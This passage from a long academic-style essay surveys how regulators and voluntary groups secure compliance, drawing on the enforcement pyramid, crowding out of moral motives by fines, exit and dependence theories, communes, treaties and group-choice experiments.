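Ayres and Braithwaite, a lawyer-economist and a criminologist, were trying to settle a long dispute among regulators and the scholars who study them over whether companies obey the law only under threat of tough penalties or whether gentle persuasion works. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and he thought both sides had misread the people involved.

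Their central premise is that people have mixed motives. Some executives comply only when it pays, most comply most of the time because it is the law, and the same person may switch between the two from one month to the next. They describe a nursing-home administrator who cared deeply about her residents but also enjoyed power and resented any questioning of her commands. They infer that people thinking about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while routine punishment insults people who were trying to behave responsibly. Punishment is also expensive, and they note that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

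In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite conclude that a regulator should persuade first, punish if persuasion fails, and forgive when the firm reforms. The regulator's responses should form a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most of the activity takes place, and harsher steps above it. In their example, a regulator starts with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the firm still does not comply, the regulator imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it.

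The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is taking a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to use it over a minor offence. A trade association whose only sanction is expulsion has the same problem.

Scholz used game theory to reach a similar policy, modelling the firm as caring only about its costs. He found that in repeated dealings a regulator does best to cooperate until the firm cheats, then punish it, then cooperate again once it complies. Braithwaite noted in 1990 that his theory and Scholz's start from opposite assumptions about motivation but both recommend regulation that is "contingently tough and forgiving".

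Etzioni's objection applies to the pyramid because regulators use both moral appeals and threats on the same firms. Ayres and Braithwaite respond by keeping the threat in the background. They suggest that trust works best when the more powerful party's power is "threatening but never threatened". They imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat while filling in his return. The thought of trouble with the tax office stops him, but he does not work out the odds. He remembers that he considers himself an honest taxpayer and moves on. A month later an auditor finds an innocent mistake and treats him as a cheat, so Smith resists. If the auditor had assumed an honest misunderstanding, Smith would probably have apologized and paid.

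The theory predicts that regulators with the most severe powers will use them least. Consistent with this, a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Grabosky and Braithwaite found a cluster that could shut down broadcasters, take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but never or hardly ever did. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. The agencies might instead have held back because their powers were too drastic to use, the problem that the intermediate steps are supposed to solve.

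Braithwaite has since cited studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues. They found that combining several interventions reduced offending more reliably than most single measures. This supports using a mixture, but it is weaker evidence on whether the order of the pyramid matters.

A second proposed pyramid covers an entire industry, with self-regulation at the bottom and successive steps leading up to detailed government rules with automatic punishment. An industry association may then discipline its own free riders to avoid stricter regulation. On this view, a voluntary programme with no penalties of its own may still be backed by the threat of legislation, even if the government has so far chosen not to legislate.

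Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuading first fails with a purely profit-seeking firm that a regulator meets only once, such as a customs offender in a foreign country. Their regulator can pursue a firm that refuses to cooperate, whereas a member of a voluntary group can resign. Hechter's theory in *Sociology of Solidarity* (2001), which stresses members' dependence on the group, is closer to this problem.

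### Who pays to punish?

Members of a voluntary group usually have to punish offenders themselves, whereas a regulator employs people to do it. Punishing takes time and money and can end friendships. James Coleman, an American sociologist, made this problem central to his account of social norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, he held that norms emerge when one person's conduct affects others who receive no compensation for it. Those people want a rule, but that does not ensure that anyone will enforce it.

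The ten-player version of the contribution game shows the difficulty. A member who contributes 10 points loses 8.6 net and gives each of the others 1.4. Suppose any member can rebuke someone who keeps everything, and each rebuke takes 0.5 points from the sender and 2 from the recipient. With five rebukes the recipient would lose 10 points, more than the 8.6 saved by keeping everything, which would be enough to make a selfish offender contribute.

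But a member who expects five others to speak up can save 0.5 points by staying silent and still collect the 1.4. A member who expects nobody else to speak up would also stay silent, because one rebuke changes nothing. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. Punishing offenders benefits the whole group, so each member would rather leave it to somebody else. *The hidden economy of esteem* describes how many theorists have applied the same argument to litter. They reasoned that if free riding explains why people who all want clean streets do not keep them clean, it should also explain why no effective norm against littering arises.

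Yet such norms do exist in many places. Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory*, distinguishes "heroic" sanctioning, where one person bears the whole burden of an effective punishment, from "incremental" sanctioning, where many people each add a little, as when twelve neighbours each greet an offender coldly. Coleman also noted that the others can reward whoever speaks up. Thanking someone is easier than confronting an offender, and a member who expects thanks may punish with some zeal. For this to work, the beneficiaries must know and talk to one another, as members of a small industry often do.

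Anger may also help enforce commitments. *Anger and Enforcement* (Akerlof, 2015) models observers who punish violations because they are angered by them, but who excuse a violation if a reasonable person in the same position would also have failed to comply. The model also accounts for what Akerlof calls corruption traps. Applied to a trade association, it suggests that once most members miss a deadline, missing it looks reasonable and nobody is angry enough to complain.

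Punishing a violation can also require spreading information about it. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* points out that if a punishment works only when many people know of the violation, it may not happen at all. Boycotts and damage to reputation work this way, but only the person who holds the keys needs to know for a ban from the boathouse to work.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn separated a member's choice of whether to comply from the choice of whether to make others comply, which gives four possible combinations.

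| | Presses others to comply | Leaves that to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | Full cooperator | Quiet cooperator |
| **Breaks the rule** | Hypocrite | Full free rider |

A hypocrite, who rebukes others but doesn't contribute, can do very well. In the ten-player example, the member who delivers the fifth rebuke gives up 0.5 points and gains 1.4 from the resulting contribution, a net gain of 0.9. Contributing would instead leave that member 8.6 points worse off. A selfish member would therefore deliver the rebuke and keep the 10 points. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in keeping it.

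He infers that hypocrisy, "though universally maligned", may help collective action start and survive. Suppose all ten members are hypocrites. Each faces nine others who would gain from rebuking, and if at least five are ready to do so, each is better off contributing. A group in which nobody wanted to comply can thus pressure itself into compliance. Hypocrisy can also help a rule survive a bad period, because members who break it still insist on it.

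The example assumes that a rebuke from a hypocrite hurts as much as one from a faithful member. That is plausible if the rebuke carries a penalty, such as a vote to suspend, but less so for moral suasion, because a neighbour who water-skis every Sunday is unlikely to persuade others to keep Sundays quiet. Exposed hypocrisy also damages the trust that quasi-voluntary compliance depends on, since it shows that even the rule's loudest defenders break it. So hypocrisy probably helps a group more when members can vote for penalties than when they can only appeal to one another.

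Peer pressure can work against the standard. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) finds in computer simulations that social norms support a central system of incentives under many conditions. But when members compete for the rewards, so that one gains at another's expense, a group may develop norms against contributing. For example, if a programme certified only the best performer each year, members would have a reason to discourage each other from trying too hard.

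### When a penalty displaces a moral motive

The two-player game illustrates Etzioni's worry. The conditional player contributes because exploiting a partner feels like a loss of 4 points. If a fine of 2 adds to that feeling, keeping everything while the partner contributes is worth 17 − 4 − 2 = 11, less than the 14 from contributing. If the fine replaces the feeling, keeping everything is worth 17 − 2 = 15, and the player stops contributing because the fine deters less than the feeling did.

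Something like this seems to have happened in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres there for 20 weeks. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a member of staff stayed behind when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

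In the six centres that introduced a fine, lateness rose over the next few weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. It changed little in the four centres without a fine. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents were late as often as when it was in force.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting but, once there was a fine, felt that they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre might do if they were persistently late, and some may have feared losing their place. A small fixed fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. On that reading, parents saw little prospect of the escalating penalties in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, so Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected the same result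 as Etzioni. The researchers counted arrivals, not motives, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) looked more directly at how people understood their decision. Their participants played managers in an industry whose firms had agreed to reduce emissions of a toxic gas. Some learned that violators faced a small chance of a small fine, and others heard of no penalty. Those facing the weak penalty cooperated less and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

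Stronger penalties restored cooperation. Tenbrunsel and Messick infer that a sanction first changes what kind of decision people think they are making, and that those who now see a business decision then weigh the size of the penalty. A weak penalty prompts people to calculate but gives them little reason to comply. The managers and their fines were imaginary, but an agreement among competing firms is closer to a voluntary industry standard than a day-care contract is.

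### Small, priced or distrusted

If the damage depends on the size of the penalty, a larger penalty should undo it. Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), supports this for rewards. They gave 160 students a test of 50 questions. Students who received no payment per answer got 28.4 right on average. Those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer averaged 23.1, and those paid a full shekel averaged 34.7.

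American workplace-safety inspection may be a case of the same thing with penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite complain that inspectors imposed petty "flea-bite fines" at most inspections, with no threat of severe punishment behind them. They argue that this destroyed cooperation without gaining any of the benefits of tough enforcement.

A penalty also does more harm if people see it as a price for permission to engage in the conduct. The Haifa fine was a fixed sum that the centres added to the bill, and parents could pay it every week without further consequence. Sanctions that increase with each offence are harder to mistake for a price, and members cannot pay to avoid a suspension.

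It also matters who imposes the penalty. Feld and Tyran (2005), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent*, tested penalties too mild to deter a selfish player in a game much like the contribution games at Berkeley. The mild penalty did not achieve compliance when the experimenter imposed it, but compliance improved considerably when the players voted for it themselves. They found that voting for the penalty led players to expect cooperation from one another, and that people tended to comply if they expected many others to comply. Groups that approved a penalty may have contained more cooperative people to begin with, so the vote may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still encouraging for voluntary programmes, whose members can choose their own penalties.

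Regulators usually cannot hold such a vote. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that escalating penalties will work as intended only where regulators can keep the law in line with what the regulated people consider right. A firm that thinks a rule is foolish will see each further step as harassment. This hypothesis is built from earlier theories and field studies and has not yet been tested directly.

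Reviews of the experimental evidence partly support Etzioni. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened moral or social motives and less often strengthened them. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results and found that punishment increased cooperation by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. These findings are compatible because a penalty can weaken people's moral motives and still raise compliance if its deterrent effect is larger than the effect of the lost motivation.

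Ayres and Braithwaite cite research on children and students in which prominent rewards and punishments made people less likely to adopt a value as their own. They conclude that a regulator should use the least pressure that will secure compliance. The weaker commitment may show only later, when the penalty is gone. This matters in practice for a voluntary group, which cannot inspect everything and may one day lose the power to punish.

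### What remains in dispute

All these theorists think a sanction affects other people as well as the offender, and does more than deter. Durkheim expected it to strengthen the feelings of people who already comply, and Levi expected it to reassure them that they are not being exploited. Etzioni, Ayres and Braithwaite add that punishment can turn willing members into hostile or calculating ones. They agree that an organization that constantly threatens its members will struggle to appeal to their conscience.

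Etzioni's theory and the enforcement pyramid conflict over the effect of a threatened punishment that everyone knows about but hardly anyone receives. By Etzioni's reasoning, an authority that uses both force and moral appeals on the same people will weaken both. The pyramid works only if members can respond sincerely to an appeal while knowing that the same authority will punish them if they refuse.

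## How freedom to leave limits what a group can enforce

A member of a voluntary group can resign when threatened with a penalty, so no member will accept a penalty that is worse for them than leaving.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways people respond when an organization they deal with gets worse. Customers can switch to another product and members can quit, which he called *exit*, or they can stay and agitate for change, which he called *voice*.

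Departures sometimes help an organization. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a teaching summary of Hirschman's book, notes that they signal dissatisfaction and may cause a group to change its practices. Economists expected departures to discipline badly run firms, but Hirschman doubted that they always did. His best-known example is the Nigerian railway, which went on performing badly although lorries were taking its traffic. The customers who cared most about bad service, and whose complaints might have forced an improvement, had left. Losing their fares put little pressure on the railway because it could fall back on public money.

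A voluntary standard can lose members in the same way. Some firms resign because the standard costs too much. Others may resign because they are tired of being associated with members who cheat, and these firms are the most likely to have rebuked the cheats.

Hirschman uses *loyalty* to mean an attachment that keeps people from leaving when they otherwise would, which gives voice time to work. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice unless people felt loyalty, whereas voice usually took time, effort and perhaps money. This assumption fits a shopper changing brands better than a firm leaving its trade association, because the firm may lose customers, information and standing even if it feels no loyalty.

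### Power as the other side of dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson offered a way to think about those losses in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to ranking people by how much power they have. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so calling a person powerful means little without specifying over whom.

Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. This power equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants the things A can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account any drawbacks of the alternative. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if she badly wants the house and no one else will lend to her.

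The lake association can threaten any household with the loss of its boathouse key. The threat is serious for a household that sails every weekend and has nowhere else to keep its boat, but it doesn't matter to a neighbour with a private jetty.

Dependence runs both ways. If one company pays a third of a trade association's dues, the association may need the company more than the company needs the association, and a threat to expel it will sound hollow. Emerson thought that unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker one then tries to reduce it. He identified four ways to do so, which here would look like this:

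- The member stops caring so much about what the association offers.
- The member finds another source, such as a rival certificate.
- The member gives the association something it comes to value, such as prestige, so that the association has more to lose from a quarrel.
- The members act together, so that the association cannot turn from one who refuses to another who is willing.

An association that puts heavy pressure on its members can therefore lose its power over them. But Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values until meeting the demand is less painful. A firm too dependent on the association to leave may come to see the standard as ordinary good practice, so that its dependence produces something very like moral commitment.

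### Dependence is useless without control

Hechter sorts sociologists' explanations of why group members stand by one another into three kinds, based on shared values, common material interests, or dependence and control. The third is his own. In *Principles of Group Solidarity* (1987), he sets it out and argues that a theory of solidarity can start from rational individuals.

His "dependence" has the same two parts as Emerson's: what the group provides and what a member could get outside it. Control is the group's ability to find out who complies and to reward or punish accordingly. Emerson's power is only a potential, and control allows a group to use it. Even if expulsion would ruin any of its members, an association cannot punish a cheat it cannot identify.

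Hechter and Kanazawa (1997), in *Sociological Rational Choice Theory*, describe compliance as a multiplicative function of dependence and control, so a group that has almost none of one gets almost no compliance, even if it has much of the other. They review cases at both extremes. Workers in Chinese state factories, as the sociologist Andrew Walder described them in the 1980s, relied on factory leaders for many benefits they could not get elsewhere and could hardly change jobs. The Dutch East India Company's agents in Asia, by contrast, saw better opportunities with the English company, and the owners in Europe were too far away to stop them defecting.

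These cases could still reflect differences in culture or conviction. Hechter and Kanazawa's earlier *Group solidarity and social order in Japan* (1993) addressed this possibility. Many people attribute Japan's low crime rate to Confucian values. Hechter and Kanazawa attribute it to people's dependence on their families, schools and firms and their visibility within them, noting that China and South Korea share many of the same cultural traits but have more crime. Comparing three countries cannot settle the question, because they differ in many other ways.

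A naval mutiny provides a closer test because the members had sworn an oath and then had a chance to leave. In May 1797 British sailors seized their ships at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, and swore to be true to the cause and to obey their elected delegates. Another fleet, at Spithead, had just won better pay and an amnesty by mutinying, without any crew defecting. The Nore sailors asked for more, but the government refused and offered amnesty to crews that abandoned the mutiny.

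Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran (2016), in *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action*, used logbooks, muster books and trial transcripts to study why some of the 33 ships in the 1797 Nore mutiny held out longer than others. They found that ideology and community ties among the sailors were not enough to sustain the mutiny. Its leaders watched suspected loyalists and punished opposition, and on about half a dozen ships they needed the guns of the flagship *Sandwich* to force reluctant crews to cooperate.

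The government's early threats seem to have helped the leaders, because sailors who expected to be hanged thought they would be safe only if the mutiny succeeded. The amnesty gave them an alternative, so leaders tried to hide it from their crews. Ships stayed in the mutiny longer when their leaders managed to do so. The mutiny collapsed without winning the sailors anything, and the navy hanged more than two dozen of them.

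Hechter was testing his own theory, and naval records are probably better evidence of what sailors had heard than of what they believed. Still, the study points out that dependence rests on what members think their alternatives are. *Group solidarity as the product of collective action*, a study of injection drug users, likewise lists ignorance of outside resources as a mark of a tightly knit group, alongside monitoring, sanctions and difficulty in leaving.

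### A model of membership

A small model illustrates how far a group can push its members before they leave. Neither Hirschman nor Hechter proposed it, and the numbers are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Value of continued membership | 10 |
| *c* | Cost of complying | varies |
| *m* | Moral cost of breaking the promise while still a member | 3 |
| *x* | Cost of leaving openly | 2 |
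| *p* | Chance that the group detects a breach | 0.5 |
| *s* | Penalty for a member who is caught | varies |

A member who complies gets *b* − *c*, and one who leaves gets −*x*. One who stays and secretly breaks the rule keeps *b*, suffers *m*, and is caught with probability *p*.

A member who is caught can pay *s* and stay, or leave and lose *b* + *x*. The member will choose the smaller loss, min(*s*, *b* + *x*). In the example, *b* + *x* is 12, so a fine of 500 deters no better than a fine of 12.

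The member complies only if complying is at least as good as both alternatives:

- Complying is at least as good as leaving if *c* ≤ *b* + *x*.
- Complying is at least as good as cheating if *c* ≤ *m* + *p* · min(*s*, *b* + *x*).

The lower of these two limits is the most expensive standard the group can sustain.

| Enforcement | Limit set by leaving | Limit set by cheating | Highest cost sustained |
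|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty of 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty of 12 or more | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Same, with *p* = 0.75 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Same, with *p* = 1 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

Large penalties raise the cost of the strictest standard the group can enforce from 3 to 9. Better inspection raises this limit to 12, but detection rates above 75 per cent do not raise it further. If the standard costs 13 and inspectors catch every violation, the member resigns.

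The term *p*(*b* + *x*) is Hechter's product of control and dependence. The model adds *m*, the member's conscience, which can sustain a modest standard when nobody is watching. The previous section gave reasons why a penalty might weaken conscience. If introducing penalties reduced *m* from 3 to 0, even the largest penalty would sustain a cost of only 6, and a fine of 2 would sustain a cost of 1, less than the appeal alone would sustain.

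The result is much worse when membership is worth nothing (*b* = 0). Members then lose 2 by leaving, so none will accept a standard that makes them lose more than 2, whatever the penalty. Suppose meeting the standard means losing 2.5, there are no penalties, and an appeal raises *m* from 1 to 3.

| | Comply | Cheat, before the appeal | Cheat, after the appeal | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
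| *b* = 0 | −2.5 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

An appeal to a cheating member's wish not to be a hypocrite can lead the member to comply or to resign. Members comply when membership is valuable, but when it is worthless they resign, because resigning is easier than complying.

An appeal can avoid this if it also makes leaving feel wrong. Suppose it adds 3 to *x* as well. A member now loses 5 by leaving and 2.5 by complying, which is the best option even with *b* = 0. This is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty. This appeal is harder to make because a member who gives proper notice has broken no promise, so the group has to argue that the standard is right or that deserting the others is shameful.

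The limit of *b* + *x* also assumes that a member can escape further penalties by leaving. It doesn't apply to a court that can collect a fine from a former member, or to a newspaper that keeps reporting what the firm did. A deposit that members forfeit on leaving raises *x* directly.

### How one departure leads to the next

So far *b* has been fixed, but the value of belonging often depends on who else belongs. A certificate that most of an industry holds means more to customers than one held by two firms.

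Suppose five firms belong to a programme, complying costs them 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and membership is worth twice the number of members. All of them can inspect one another perfectly, so they either comply or leave. If leaving is free, this happens:

| Members | Value of membership | Highest cost among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11 | That firm leaves |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | That firm leaves |
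| 3 | 6 | 7 | That firm leaves |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | That firm leaves |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | The last firm leaves |

At the start, only one of the five firms would have been better off leaving, and only by one point. Together, the five gained 50 points from a programme that cost them 35. If firms lose one point by leaving, that firm does no worse by staying, and if it stays, so do all the others.

The programme is still fragile, because it would collapse if it lost its most willing member. If the firm with a cost of 11 closes down for some unrelated reason, the other four remain, because membership is worth 8, leaving costs 1, and none of them has a cost above 9. But if the firm with a cost of 3 closes down, the firm with a cost of 11 leaves, followed by those with costs of 9, 7 and 5. This resembles Hirschman's worry about the railway's best customers, although here the willing member matters because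 it would have stayed when others left, not because it would have complained.

The other four firms could also keep the reluctant firm by asking less of it. If it leaves, each of them immediately loses 2 points, or 8 in total, but it would stay for a concession worth 1 point. Canada and Japan had this kind of leverage when they won credit for their forests under the Kyoto Protocol.

The same arithmetic can help a promise spread. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China but ended within a generation. Hechter and Kanazawa report political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation that parents formed associations and pledged neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family that joined added possible husbands for the other members' daughters, so the pledge became easier to keep as it spread.

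### How groups raise the cost of leaving

Communes are the extreme case of groups that demand a lot from members who are legally free to leave. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. The nine that lasted at least 25 years were more likely than the others to have required members to hand over their property, give up comforts such as alcohol, wear a uniform style of dress, or confess their faults in public. Some refused to refund members' contributions if they left.

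Kanter called such practices commitment mechanisms. Several raise *x*, since members who have signed over a farm cannot take it when they leave. Others affect *b* by cutting off rival attachments. Celibacy and free love, for example, both keep couples from becoming more attached to each other than to the commune.

Some of the practices may work by affecting who joins. The economist Laurence Iannaccone, whose research Hechter and Kanazawa also review, argued that strict churches thrive because their odd and burdensome demands deter people who would contribute little. On that account, a strict commune lasts because of who joins it, and its members might have stayed even if they had lost nothing by leaving.

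The anthropologist Richard Sosis tested these ideas on larger samples. In a study of 200 nineteenth-century communes, he found that religious ones outlived secular ones. He and Eric Bressler then counted the demanding requirements that 83 communes imposed, such as bans on certain foods or on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number made no clear difference to how long secular ones lasted. If hardship kept members only by making it harder to leave, it should have worked in both. Sosis suggests that members accept sacrifices more readily when a sacred belief gives those sacrifices meaning. If he is right, a secular group such as a trade association may struggle to build commitment by adding paperwork.

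Hechter (1990), in *The Attainment of Solidarity in Intentional Communities*, claims that dependence and control explain the success of communes better than the conventional sociological account does. Communes are easy to monitor, since people who eat and work together notice who is missing. However, none of this evidence measures compliance, and a commune can survive for decades while its members quietly ignore many of its rules.

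Members of Israeli kibbutzim traditionally shared income equally, so a skilled engineer received no more than an unskilled labourer but could earn much more in the city. The economist Ran Abramitzky, in *The Limits of Equality* (2008), treated the kibbutz as a group that has to keep its most productive members from leaving. Members owned the property jointly and could not take out a share when they left. In his model, this communal wealth made membership more valuable, and members lost that value by leaving.

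His evidence fits this account. More educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. After a financial crisis in the 1980s wiped out much of the movement's wealth, many kibbutzim began to pay people according to their work, though the richer ones kept more equality. Belief in equality may have weakened for other reasons in the same years, but that alone would not explain why wealth made a difference.

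The timing of benefits matters as well as their size. Hechter's book discusses rotating credit associations, whose members all pay into a pot and take turns collecting it. Suppose twelve households each pay in $100 a month. The household that collects $1,200 in January has contributed $100 and owes another $1,100, so it would gain by leaving without paying the rest. The household that collects last doesn't have this incentive, so an association can give the late turns to the people it trusts least. A programme that hands out its certificate on the day of signing lets every member take the benefit and then leave, as the January household could.

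### Treaties that enforce themselves

States cannot easily use the methods of communes. States can refuse to sign a treaty that would lock them in, and no authority above them can collect a fine after they leave. Barrett therefore looks for treaties that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would gain by withdrawing and no outsider would gain by joining.

In the ten-player contribution game, each player who contributes 10 points gives 1.4 points to every player, including those who stay out. Suppose some players sign an agreement to contribute, but drop it if it leaves them with fewer than the 10 points they would each have without it.

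With eight signatories, each ends with 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 points. If one withdraws, the other seven would get only 9.8 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one who withdrew ends with 10. Since that is less than 11.2, nobody withdraws. With nine signatories, each ends with 12.6 points, but if one withdraws, the other eight continue, and the one who withdrew ends with 10 + 11.2 = 21.2. One player therefore leaves, and the agreement settles at eight signatories.

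Each of the eight members stays in the treaty because the other seven would abandon it if that member left. They would do so only because continuing would no longer benefit them. If the treaty were still worthwhile without the deserter, abandoning it as punishment would hurt the remaining members, so the deserter need not believe a threat to do so.

If the joint account is instead multiplied by 4, each contribution gives everybody 4 points, and full cooperation would leave each player with 40. But three signatories are enough to make the agreement worthwhile, at 12 points each, and a fourth would do better to stay out, so the agreement settles at three. Barrett's work is best known for showing that when the potential gains from cooperation are large, a self-enforcing treaty may attract few members, because those few will keep cooperating without the rest.

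The solution is to change what outsiders receive. Barrett's favourite example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between members and non-members. A country that stayed out still benefited from the protection of the ozone layer but lost part of its market. In the membership model, the trade rule raised *b*, and raised it more as more countries joined.

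It is easier for negotiators to ask for less. In the model, a group with *m* = 3 can achieve perfect compliance without penalties if it writes a standard that costs no more than 3. The political scientist George Downs, with David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who saw that states usually comply with treaties and rarely punish one another, and concluded that enforcement matters little. The Chayeses argued that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff, so states need help and clarification more than threats.

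Downs and his colleagues replied that the record could equally reflect how little most treaties require. They measured a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a larger penalty to hold. If states anticipate this and sign mostly shallow agreements, observers will see high compliance and little punishment but learn almost nothing about what would happen under a deep treaty.

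Depth is hard to measure because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty, so the argument does not prove that any particular agreement is shallow. It also does not refute the Chayeses in cases where a government is willing to comply but lacks the means, because a penalty does not provide what is missing, such as a laboratory.

### The case for an open door

A group could enforce more if it stopped members from leaving, but this may deter people from joining, because they consider beforehand whether they will be able to leave.

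Suppose membership in a group is worth 10 to a firm, but the group's standard will cost the firm either 4 or 20. The firm thinks the two costs are equally likely and will learn which it faces only after joining. If it could never leave or cheat, it would expect to pay 12 on average and would refuse to join. If it can leave at a cost of 2, it will stay and gain 6 when the standard costs 4, and leave and lose 2 when the standard costs 20. It gains 2 on average, so it joins. The group then has an even chance of keeping a complying member it would not otherwise have had. Any exit cost above 6 would deter the firm from joining.

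The legal scholar Laurence Helfer makes a similar argument about treaties in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). A withdrawal clause works as insurance, so it can encourage states to sign, and to accept stronger obligations than they would if bound permanently. This partly answers Downs and his colleagues, since a group that members can leave may be able to set a more demanding standard. It will probably also lose more members when the standard turns out to be burdensome.

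The freedom to leave also restrains leaders. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* restates Hirschman's theory as a game in which leaders can prevent a harmful exit by choosing a policy that members will accept. Members also lose something by taking part in setting the policy, but in return they get a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. Members who could not leave would have less bargaining power.

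The same bargaining can weaken a standard. If the burden of complying is 14 points for a member and its loss from leaving would be 12, the leaders can keep it by cutting 2 points from the requirements. They have the same reason to do this whether the cut removes pointless reporting, which is an improvement, or the safety test for which the group exists, which is a loss.

Locking members in also raises a moral objection. Tufts University's summary calls exit a human right and treats it as a sign of oppression when people can neither leave nor speak. The Nore leaders held some of their ships by concealing the amnesty, and sailors who might have saved themselves stayed until it was too late. The objection is weaker for companies than for sailors, but a programme that keeps its members by hiding their alternatives will lose its hold on them as soon as they find out.

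A notice period is a compromise that lets a member leave but requires it to keep complying for a while, which gives the others time to persuade it to stay. It did little in Canada's case, because Canada had left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could add up its emissions for the five-year commitment period.

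## Experiments in which members choose their group

When members are free to leave, a group that punishes might lose them to one that does not, or it might attract people who will contribute only if others do, because penalties keep the others contributing. Experimental economists have tested which happens by letting players choose a group before each round of a contribution game.

### A group with penalties and a group without

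Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups. Each participant had 20 points to keep or contribute to their group's joint account. The account grew by 60 per cent, and only that group's members shared it.

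Everyone then received another 20 points. In one group, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could spend these points on punishing or rewarding them. A point spent on punishment took 3 points from the recipient, and a point spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. Members of the other group could not punish or reward anyone. A player earned 40 points if nobody contributed, and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished.

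| | Round 1 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players in the group with sanctions | 37% | 93% |
| Average contribution there | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| Average contribution in the other group | 7.3 | 0 |
| Average earnings with sanctions | 38.1 | about 51.5 |
| Average earnings in the other group | 44.4 | 40 |

At first, the group with sanctions earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions of 12.7 points would have produced average earnings of 47.6, but punishment reduced earnings by about 9.5 points per member. Free riders did especially badly in this group, earning 30.2 points compared with 49.7 in the group without sanctions.

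Free riding in the group without sanctions increased in round 2, but free riders gain only when others contribute, and contributions there were collapsing. From round 5 onwards, players who contributed at least 15 points in the group with sanctions earned more than those who contributed 5 or less in the group without them. By round 10, the average contribution in the group with sanctions had reached 18 points.

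This was started by the roughly 13 per cent of all players who chose the group with sanctions in round 1, contributed at least 15 points and punished others. Those who arrived later adapted quickly. In 80 per cent of moves into the group, the player raised their contribution, and in 27 per cent they went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

Most newcomers also began punishing at once, so the second-order free-rider problem was mild here. Once nearly everyone contributed, there was so little to punish that members who punished earned less than 2 per cent below those who did not.

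Rewards were much less effective. They had no clear effect on what the recipient contributed next, and when Gürerk offered players a group with rewards but no punishment, contributions in that group started fairly high and then fell. In another experiment, he told new players how earlier sessions had gone. These players joined the punishing group more readily and wasted fewer points on punishment, so players were probably reluctant to join at first partly because they didn't foresee that the group would do well.

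### Volunteers and conscripts

Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, distinguish two ways voluntary membership may help cooperation. It may bring cooperative people together, or it may let them threaten to leave if others free-ride. A group that punishes free-riders could therefore succeed as much because of who joins it as because of its penalties.

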